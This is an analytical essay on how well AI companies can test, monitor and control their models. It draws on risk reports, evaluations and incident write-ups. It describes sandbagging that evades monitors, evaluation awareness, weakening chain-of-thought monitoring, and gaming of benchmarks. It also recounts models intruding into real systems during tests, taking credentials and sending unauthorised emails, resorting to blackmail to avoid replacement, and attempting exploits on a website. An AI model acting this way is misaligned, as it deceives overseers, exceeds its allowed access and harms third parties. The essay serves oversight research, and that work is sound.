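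One argument that an AI system is safe is that it isn't capable enough to get past its overseers. That argument depends on an upper limit on the system's ability, which testers are finding hard to establish. METR (2026) tried to set one for Claude Mythos 5 with 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit without more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on trends across earlier models and information from Anthropic.

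A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that Astra, when told to sandbag, seems able to do so without alerting monitors designed to detect it. A lack of alerts from those monitors is therefore much less reassuring, though this is not evidence that Astra sandbags unprompted. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

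Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and obtained the answers, so its score partly reflected something other than research skill.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. It makes a clean test record weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves better in tests than in use. Testers look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or in its internal states. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 showed awareness of alignment testing in 14 per cent of samples.

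Newer models have higher rates of evaluation awareness, though the methods of measuring it differ. OpenAI reports how often it appears in models' written reasoning, both in Apollo's tests and in OpenAI's own simulation of employees' tasks. For Anthropic's models, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the share of audit transcripts in which investigators linked internal signs of awareness to a concrete choice by the model.

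| Model | Kind of evidence | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Written reasoning, Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning, Apollo's tests | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Written reasoning, Apollo's tests | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Written reasoning, simulated employee tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning, simulated employee tasks | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal states, behavioural audit | 32% |
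| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal states, behavioural audit | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal states, behavioural audit | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal states, behavioural audit | 43% |

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, given its rates of evaluation awareness and the short time for testing. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months. The evaluator, Neo Research, found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

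Testers could discard every run in which a model mentions a test, but awareness is "not always verbalized", as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 puts it. Discarding 41 per cent of 20,000 clean runs would leave 11,800, which would still give a limit of about 0.025 per cent, but the model may have recognised many of those runs as tests too. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises this objection to a test in which Astra never took a planted opportunity to cheat, while GPT-5.6 Sol attempted it 55.4 per cent of the time at maximum effort. It argues that a more able model that writes less is probably more aware of tests and less likely to mention them. This is plausible, but the written reasoning can't confirm it or rule it out.

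To put a bound on failure, evaluators need to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs in one environment, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

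*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose or a false one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This is compatible with the Fable result, because the added sentence there also told the model what the benchmark measured. Nobody can therefore correct a test result by a standard amount, or even assume that it is too favourable.

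### One failure and many successes

One failure disproves the claim that a system never fails, but no number of clean trials can prove it. At 95 per cent confidence, 20,000 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from zero to one in 6,700, while one failure in 20,000 trials implies a rate of at least about one in 390,000. At 100 million tasks a day, that would mean at least 250 failures daily if real use resembled the test.

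A failed safety test can also be hard to interpret. The AI Security Institute could not tell how much Astra's attacks on simulated targets depended on its suspicion that they were simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are simulated, its failures are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models overstepped after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated.

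Incidents can outweigh a lot of reassuring evidence. In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In September, six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI revised it to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

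## What has been observed in deployed systems and inside AI companies

Researchers who study AI systems doing real work see them under real conditions. But because nobody planted the faults, researchers have no list of known faults to check their findings against, and often no record of how many chances the system had to misbehave. Calculating a failure rate requires counting both failures and opportunities to fail. A single incident shows that a failure can happen, but not how often.

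### Anthropic's measures of its own agents

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how they divide their computing power. It also gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Using ratings by its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. The share was under 1 per cent in February, so the amount of work that needs overseeing is growing fast.

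The oversight measure concerns Anthropic's ability to oversee what agents do on its systems and its ability to intervene, which Anthropic treats separately in its August 2026 risk report. Asynchronous monitoring, which is mostly automated, reviews agents' activity afterwards. Blocking interventions include reviews of code changes, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) and classifiers that can stop an action. In the terms used earlier, the monitoring is oversight and the blocking is control. The difference matters because an agent can do a lot before its activity is reviewed. If it takes 50 actions a minute and a monitor reads its log an hour later, it will already have taken 3,000 actions.

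A measure of oversight on Anthropic's systems omits what Claude does on systems run by others, which is a large omission. In its February risk report, Anthropic said it expected the public, major governments and other technology companies to use Claude Opus 4.6 substantially, and that it knew less about the nature of that use than about its own use.

Even inside the company, the share of actions that monitors cover can be a poor guide to the share of risk they cover. If monitors read 98 per cent of agents' actions, and the other 2 per cent come from agents that can alter the training of the next model, most of the danger may lie in that 2 per cent. In a similar case, disclosed in the August report according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, unrestricted agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Coverage also doesn't measure detection or correction, the other two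 factors in Manheim and Homewood's metric.

### The risk reports of February and August 2026

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish risk reports, and the February report was the first under the policy's current version. Its section on sabotage covers the risk that an AI will use its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". It believed that Opus 4.6 did not consistently pursue any dangerous goal and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence for this.

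The report also describes a low-risk and a high-risk situation. If models could not reliably do complex technical work, and people always reviewed and reworked their output, Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely. If models routinely carried out major technical work with very little human oversight, as senior employees do, it would consider sabotage "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on the monitoring. In February, Anthropic was already using Opus 4.6 both with and without human operators. AI-led research has increased since then, which has moved the company towards the high-risk situation, although people still supervise that work.

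NDTV quotes Anthropic as reporting that Opus 4.6, while working, sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. In rare instances it sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and in internal pilot use it aggressively acquired authentication tokens, the digital credentials that give access to a system. Without a rate, a reader cannot tell whether "rare" means one task in a thousand or one in a million.

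Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report raised the risk rating to "low" and disclosed an internal model that the company did not plan to release and that appeared more powerful than its best public one. Including such models is one of the most useful features of the risk reports, because an unreleased model can still write code and run experiments inside the company, where customers and most outside testers will never see it.

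The August report's argument starts from an accounting identity. Misalignment is either known or unknown, and the unknown kind is either pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in narrow ones. The risk from each kind is the probability p that it occurs, times the expected harm h if it does, times the fraction u of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent:

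total risk = Σ p × h × u

where the sum runs over the three kinds. Anthropic then argues in words that each product is small. It calls severe pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about "very unlikely". It considers safeguards likely to limit catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to limit harm from the unknown pervasive kind.

For unknown misalignment, none of these factors comes from counting cases, because no cases have been recognised. thezvi also objects that the factors are not independent. If a model is pervasively misaligned and nobody knows, the monitoring has already failed, so it is less likely to prevent the harm.

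An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a company's monitoring is good, missing 5 per cent of misconduct, and a 10 per cent chance that it is poor, missing 90 per cent. The overall chance of missing an act of misconduct is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 13.5 per cent

If the monitoring has missed one such act, the chance that the monitoring is the poor kind rises from 10 per cent to two thirds (0.09 / 0.135), and the chance that it misses the next act rises to about 62 per cent. Multiplying the probability of undetected misalignment by the original 13.5 per cent would therefore understate the risk more than fourfold. Anthropic's weaker wording for the unknown pervasive kind allows for some of this, but "somewhat likely" is too vague to show how much.

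Misalignment confined to a narrow context could also be a serious concern, even if it is rare across all situations. Pervasive misalignment would probably show up somewhere in training or testing. But as thezvi points out, the narrow context might be one in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or has a lot to gain.

### Written reasoning as a weakening signal

Much of the monitoring at AI companies relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Models often have to work through a hard problem in writing to solve it. If training rewards only the final result, not the reasoning, a model has no direct incentive to keep misconduct out of what it writes. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking how its alignment training carries over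 to new situations. He also reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

The decline became clear within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their written reasoning looked like. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced how successive stages of a model's development affect how much it can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. An increase in either makes monitoring less dependable.

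Both tend to rise as models become more capable. The first rises when a base model (one trained on a large body of text, with no further training) gets better at predicting text. Researchers measure this by perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. Some changes to the model's architecture have the same effect. The second can rise with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

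Pachocki gives similar reasons from experience with OpenAI's models, which can do more without written reasoning and are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. A further reason is that agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate what they grade from the reasoning they try to leave ungraded. Anthropic has had trouble with this too. According to thezvi, its August risk report disclosed that it had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure to a considerable extent.

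Evidence from outside OpenAI supports the same conclusion. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiles evidence that base models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. Comparing perplexity across companies would take some care. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity per piece.

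OpenAI calls its two quantities imperfect proxies, and they are proxies for ability rather than conduct. A model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, or can disguise that reasoning, may not do either in practice. But as models need to write less down, developers gradually lose an argument for safety. When a model could not plan anything elaborate without writing the plan down, a clean record of its reasoning was good evidence that it had no such plan.

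Comparing incident counts over time also becomes harder. If a company's agents misbehave 100 times a month throughout a year, while the share its monitors catch falls from 90 to 60 per cent, its recorded incidents will fall by a third.

Pachocki does not consider the problem insurmountable, and hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal activity. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved towards similar work. Such monitors may eventually replace some of what is being lost, but they will need their own bounds, because the track record of monitoring written reasoning does not apply to them.

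### Whether training fixes carry over

If monitoring catches a fault, developers usually train the model not to repeat it. Control then depends on whether the model also avoids similar faults. An online shop might train its agent on 50 examples in which removing the check for stolen cards is wrong. The agent could learn to leave all security checks alone, or it could learn to leave only that one alone and delete the fraud log instead, and it would pass a test about card checks either way.

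*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), a study of older Claude models, found that some training improved behaviour beyond the situations it covered and some did not. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although advising is a very different task from acting. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits.

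This suggests that a model learns more from reasons than from examples of the right answer, at least for the dilemmas in the study. Chen and colleagues' AI agents also found fixes that carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen. But in December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to very different situations in experiments, while Lindsey was describing what often happens across a company's efforts.

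Pachocki describes a weakness in each of the two main methods. In the first, developers reward good behaviour while a model learns to achieve goals. This works well on average but depends on whether the training covered situations like the ones the model will meet. In an incident this year involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents respected a limit on manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. In the second, developers train a model on texts chosen to encourage it to think in an aligned way. That effect can wear off after enough further training on very hard objectives, because the model may learn to bend good-sounding reasoning to fit the goal. The stories and constitutional documents in Kutasov and colleagues' study seem closest to this second method, so it matters whether their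 effect survives the rest of a new model's training.

If a company trains a model on its past incidents and they don't recur, that is only weak evidence that the model will behave well in other situations, because the training may generalize poorly. A good test score is weak evidence for the same reason when the model was trained on cases like those in the test.

### Real intrusions that began as tests

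The most serious incidents of 2026 mostly started in evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is normal in such tests, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds before release.

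In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, this time in a test that had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that lets it continue, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In the four earlier cases, people had set up the environment wrongly, but a dependable agent would still have stopped when it saw signs that the targets were real.

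TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This is not a reliable estimate of how often Claude attacks real systems when it can. Anthropic chose those runs because it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the connection may not have been open and useful to the model in all of them. If, for example, it was open and useful in only 600, the rate among real opportunities was one in 100.

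The larger search that followed covered about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, or about one per 120 million transcripts. That figure is even less meaningful as a rate, because the search deliberately included many kinds of record, such as training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity, in which the model may have had no opportunity to break into anything.

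### Incidents in a memo on developers' control

*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses incidents like these to argue that automated training "grows" AI systems that their developers do not understand, and that the developers can only patch faults one at a time. MIRI is a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The memo's examples come from very different settings, which it does not always distinguish clearly.

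One of the memo's most alarming examples comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which placed models in fictional companies. Models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. Anthropic describes these as experimental scenarios in a 2026 follow-up, which adds four more kinds of failure, also in simulations, including covert changes to code and help with fraud. The memo quotes the phrase "artificial setup" only for a scenario in which models took actions that would have led to a death. The experiments show that models will do such things under pressure that researchers arranged, but they do not estimate how often this happens in real workplaces.

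A second example is harder to classify. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model was taking a staged hacking test when one of the target computers failed to start. The model obtained the answer anyway by using a real, unplanned weakness in the system that hosted the test, which gave it extra access. The memo's account broadly matches OpenAI's system card for o1, but leaves out OpenAI's interpretation. OpenAI considered the behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, but also saw elements of power seeking in it, because the model had gained the extra access when its assigned route was blocked.

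The memo's evidence from ordinary use includes an estimate that 76,000 conversations a day have "severe reality distortion potential". The estimate comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000. The daily figure applies that rate to a much larger volume of conversations. It counts conversations that could distort a person's view of reality, not people who became deluded, so it does not measure the "AI-caused psychosis" that the memo discusses alongside it. Still, it is the only one of these three examples that gives a rate from real use.

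The incidents differ in whether the setting was staged and whether anything real was affected:

| Incident | Setting | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail and leaks, 2025 | Fictional companies | Nothing outside the experiment |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Hacking test | The system hosting the test |
| Four Claude intrusions, 2026 | Hacking tests connected to the internet by mistake | Other organisations' systems |
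| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | Hacking test with deliberate internet access | The live internet |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Internal pilot use | Authentication tokens |
| xAI's Grok, 2025 | Public chatbot | Antisemitic remarks to the public |

The record supports the claim that developers cannot reliably predict or direct what their models will do, which is narrower than the claim in the memo's title. xAI was trying to make Grok a truth-seeking system and, as MIRI recounts, ended up adding awkward instructions to suppress particular faults. But xAI could still change those instructions. The incidents in the table were failures to direct models, and often to oversee them, but none left a developer unable to stop its model.

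### Unnoticed failures and companies reporting on themselves

One of Anthropic's four intrusions took place in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, so any list of known incidents compiled in between would have omitted it. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which staff found only while gathering material to share with METR. thezvi adds that the first search began only after events at OpenAI, and asks whether Anthropic would notice if its models were misbehaving.

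The later search was much more thorough. Anthropic first scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that finds each incident with probability d finds all four with probability d⁴, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives d ≈ 0.47. At 95 per cent confidence, then, the result is compatible with a search that misses just over half of all incidents. The four also came from tests by a single partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would recognise a different kind of misconduct. In addition, Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

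The company also decides what outsiders see, and better searching would not change that. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test whether its argument was coherent but not whether its observations were complete. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

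METR had much better access for its October assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, but could not publish most of its key evidence because Anthropic had redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, where they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams, report incidents and check the company's measurements.

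People outside AI companies can sometimes detect an AI agent's attempted attack directly. A notice in *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 in which AI agents attempted exploits on the group's website during another organisation's alignment evaluation. Epoch AI published the incident report itself, which website owners can do because an attack leaves traces on their own machines. If an agent quietly weakened a safety experiment inside an AI company, there would be no outside victim to report it.

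The number of incidents a company discloses also depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. A company that searches 481 million transcripts and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that searches none. Until outsiders can check how much each company searched, a ranking by disclosed incidents would mainly penalize companies for searching.

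## Extrapolating to AI systems that do not yet exist

Researchers cannot yet test whether developers will still be able to stop much stronger AI systems, because nobody has built those systems. Instead, they take a few rates measured today, assume rules for how those rates interact as AI improves, and calculate what follows. The result can depend more on the assumed rules than on the measurements.

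### Two pools of AI labour

In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published what it believes is the first quantitative model of the race between AI systems and the people trying to oversee them. David Johnston wrote most of it, with a lot of help from AI. The model divides the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI into two pools. Cooperative labour tends to produce successors that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour tends to produce successors that resist both. Each kind of successor tends to produce more of its own kind. One AI system can contribute to both pools. If it acts uncooperatively in 5 per cent of its tasks, 5 per cent of its labour is uncooperative.

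Three processes change the balance. Through self-propagation, each pool reproduces itself. Through leakage, cooperative labour accidentally produces some uncooperative successors, for example because a training method rewarded something its designers hadn't noticed. Detection and repair shrink the uncooperative pool, but only where developers have both noticed a kind of misbehaviour and fixed it. EleutherAI's central estimates have very different foundations:

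| Quantity | Central estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that developers observe | 2.5% of tasks | OpenAI's monitoring and Google DeepMind's audits |
| Share of all misbehaviour that they observe | 50% | Judgement, from tests of AI monitors and data on cyberattacks |
| Time for a known fault to become half as common | 4 months | Audit scores in five Anthropic model reports |
| Leakage | 6.2% | Calculated by assuming that today's level of misbehaviour is stable |
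| Self-propagation, relative to cooperative labour | Equal | Assumption |
| Skill at evading monitors, relative to skill at monitoring | Double | Assumption |

The first two rows imply that 5 per cent of AI labour is uncooperative today, twice what developers see.

### Why the uncooperative share settles near 25 per cent

The uncooperative pool grows from 5 per cent to about 25 per cent of AI labour, and the model's equations show why it stops there. If 25 of 100 units of AI labour are uncooperative, those 25 reproduce themselves in building the next generation, and 6.2 per cent of the other 75 leaks into the uncooperative pool, which makes about 29.7 uncooperative units. Developers catch and fix about 19 per cent of these, leaving 24. Most of what they catch is wasted, so total output falls to about 96 units and the uncooperative share is still 25 per cent.

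Developers initially catch and fix 28 per cent of uncooperative labour. This figure falls to 19 per cent as uncooperative labour gets better at avoiding detection. If it stayed at 28 per cent, the uncooperative share would settle near 16 per cent. Without self-propagation, leakage alone would hold that share near 5 per cent. Most of the result therefore comes from self-propagation and improving evasion, both of which EleutherAI had to assume.

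EleutherAI counts any share above 10 per cent as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. The model is also less informative above 10 per cent, because it leaves out how a large uncooperative pool might fight back and how an alarmed industry might respond. On the central path, the share passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after AI labour starts contributing as much to AI development as human labour does. EleutherAI estimates that AI labour will reach that level in about a year.

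### What would keep the share below 10 per cent

Conditions might be more favourable than EleutherAI assumes. The share stays below 10 per cent if leakage from AI labour is half the estimate, or if uncooperative labour reproduces itself about 30 per cent less effectively than cooperative labour. Developers could also keep it below 10 per cent by tripling their monitoring effort relative to AI development, or by fixing known faults six times as fast. But faster repair has sharply diminishing returns. Even at extreme speeds, it only lowers the share to about 8 per cent, because developers can't fix faults that haven't been noticed.

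Improving only what people contribute, such as human developers' error rate, makes no lasting difference, because the model holds human labour constant while AI labour grows without limit, so the fraction of the work people do shrinks towards zero. The model also implies that the speed of AI progress doesn't affect where the share ends up, because it assumes that building AI, monitoring it and evading monitors all speed up together. If AI progress slowed to half its present pace and developers kept fixing faults as quickly as they do now, they would fix twice as many per doubling of AI labour, which would help but is well short of sixfold.

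The most important assumption is that all misbehaviour spreads itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that most misbehaviour today does not, but expects this to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spread itself, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5 per cent. The forecast can therefore be alarming or mild, depending on a fraction that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

### Good paths and bad paths that look alike

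EleutherAI wants to build an early warning system for loss of control. To see whether one could work, the group ran the model many times with different values for seven uncertain quantities. The uncooperative share stayed below 10 per cent in 35 per cent of runs. That result depends on the ranges EleutherAI chose, so it is not an estimate of the chance that AI will go well. When the rates of leakage and self-propagation were allowed to fluctuate over time, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10 per cent fell to between 20 and 29 per cent.

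The rate of observed misbehaviour when AI labour matches human labour partly predicts whether a run ends well. If that rate is no higher than today's, 60 per cent of runs end well, compared with 29 per cent if it is higher. These figures imply that the rate is no higher than today's in only about a fifth of runs.

Passing the test is far from proof of safety. For every good path in the sample, there is a bad path whose observed rate of misbehaviour always stays within two percentage points of the good path's. This can happen because developers see only the true rate multiplied by the share of misbehaviour they notice. They observe a rate of 2.4 per cent if 4 per cent of labour is uncooperative and they notice 60 per cent of it, but also if 12 per cent is uncooperative and they notice 20 per cent of it. A high observed rate does prove that something is wrong, since the true rate can't be lower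 than the observed one.

Sudden failures are easier to see than gradual ones. EleutherAI applied the model to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which one new generation of AI turns against its developers. Newly uncooperative systems need time to get better at evading monitors, so observed misbehaviour rises before it falls. Recovering from the failure is much harder than detecting it. With 90 per cent leakage, monitoring and repair would both have to become 30 times more productive just to hold the uncooperative share slightly above 10 per cent.

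### The prediction that has some support

The model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in an unchanged older AI model. EleutherAI checked this against Anthropic's model reports, which include scores for the same older models on successive versions of an automated audit called Petri. The scores tended to rise with newer versions.

This is weak support for the forecast, because the same result would be expected on any account in which audits get better. The AI models that judged the transcripts also changed from report to report, so some of the rise may come from stricter judges. The result also has no bearing on self-propagation, on which the 25 per cent depends. A more demanding prediction, still unresolved, is that if developers do not increase their effort on monitoring and repair, observed misbehaviour will rise faster as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.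 EleutherAI expects evidence of misbehaviour passing from one model to another to appear at the same time.

Old models could also help show how much misbehaviour developers are missing now. EleutherAI recommends preserving these models, along with their audits and a sample of their work. Once new audits stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model, the rate they measure should be close to the true one, and comparing it with the original audit's result would show how much that audit missed. This would take time, but it would replace one of the weakest estimates in the model with a measurement.

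### A race between capability and oversight

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied the speed of progress directly. They model an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement makes progress faster and faster. In one version, published in October, a fixed share θ of AI labour works on oversight and the rest on capability. If A is capability and S is oversight, they grow at the rates

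A′ = c A^(1−β) × [(1 − θ)kA]^λ

S′ = c_S S^(1−β_S) × [θkA]^(λ_S)

Here λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c and k are constants. Oversight research has its own λ and β.

In the long run, the ratio of oversight to capability falls towards zero if capability has the larger value of λ − β, and grows without limit if oversight does. The share θ matters in the long run only if the two values are exactly equal. For capability, Li and colleagues use 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39, taken from an earlier working paper. They give no estimate for oversight. If oversight's value were 0.2, the ratio would eventually fall towards zero whether developers devoted 5 or 95 per cent of AI labour to oversight.

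That result is derived from two equations rather than from evidence about oversight research, and it assumes that both fields follow the same simple law all the way to infinite capability. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that safety spending is useless, because it can still change how far oversight gets before a given date and how long people have to intervene. They also point out that using S/A to measure whether oversight is adequate is an assumption. They suggest measuring the returns to oversight research as well as its budget.

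Another part of the paper asks how early an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress. The answer depends on whether progress comes in many small improvements or a few large ones:

| Size of each improvement | Average time to the explosion | Average time until it is detectable | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
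| 100% | 19.0 months | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |

Li and colleagues stress that the months are illustrations, not forecasts. The observer in the calculation sees every improvement, knows the original pace and the size of the possible acceleration, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of error. Real observers have much less information. EleutherAI's finding that sudden failures are easier to see is compatible with this, because a large jump can be obvious and still leave little time to act.

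### A reviewer who gets tired

Some of the extra monitoring that EleutherAI recommends may be wasted. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a person who approves or rejects an AI agent's riskier actions. An AI model scored the risk of 125 actions, such as installing software or deploying code, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no errors up to a certain number of cases, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20 per cent.

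If a reviewer starts to tire after 25 cases, 57 per cent of dangerous actions get through when every action is sent for review, and 42 per cent get through when only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions are sent. If the reviewer lasts for 50 cases, 39 per cent get through when every action is sent, and 22 per cent at the best setting.

No human reviewer took part, and Turan says that the curve follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The high percentages also reflect a set of actions that were chosen to be difficult and that Turan labelled alone. The model does offer an explanation of how more review could do harm. In the model, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, while an action that skips review is never caught, so the harm comes from routine cases that use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives. If the reviewer could take the riskiest cases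 first, adding more at the end of the queue would never make things worse. A company can sort a backlog this way, but not a stream of requests from agents that are waiting for an answer.

### The slow executive

Even a reviewer who never tired would be slow. In *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, compares people overseeing superintelligence to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. In what feels to the executive like an eight-hour day, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, explains in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the staff mean well, but they route decisions around the executive because waiting delays them so much, and they gradually take over the company's management. He finds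 this "quite persuasive".

The analogy holds best on this point about incentives. People can lose control even if no AI system tries to take it, because each decision to delegate saves time. A company that reviews its agents' logs an hour late is already in a mild version of the executive's position.

The comparison with an executive and staff holds less well for what people can do about the agents' speed. An AI company can pause its agents, test copies of them or restore an earlier version, which an executive can't do with staff. Speed alone therefore doesn't remove control, but keeping control slows the work. An agent that worked 50 times as fast as a person, and waited for that person to follow every step, would spend about 98 per cent of its time waiting. A company whose competitors didn't wait would be under great pressure to stop waiting too. People can also use AI overseers that work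 at the agents' speed, if they can trust them, and EleutherAI's model is meant to help answer whether they can.

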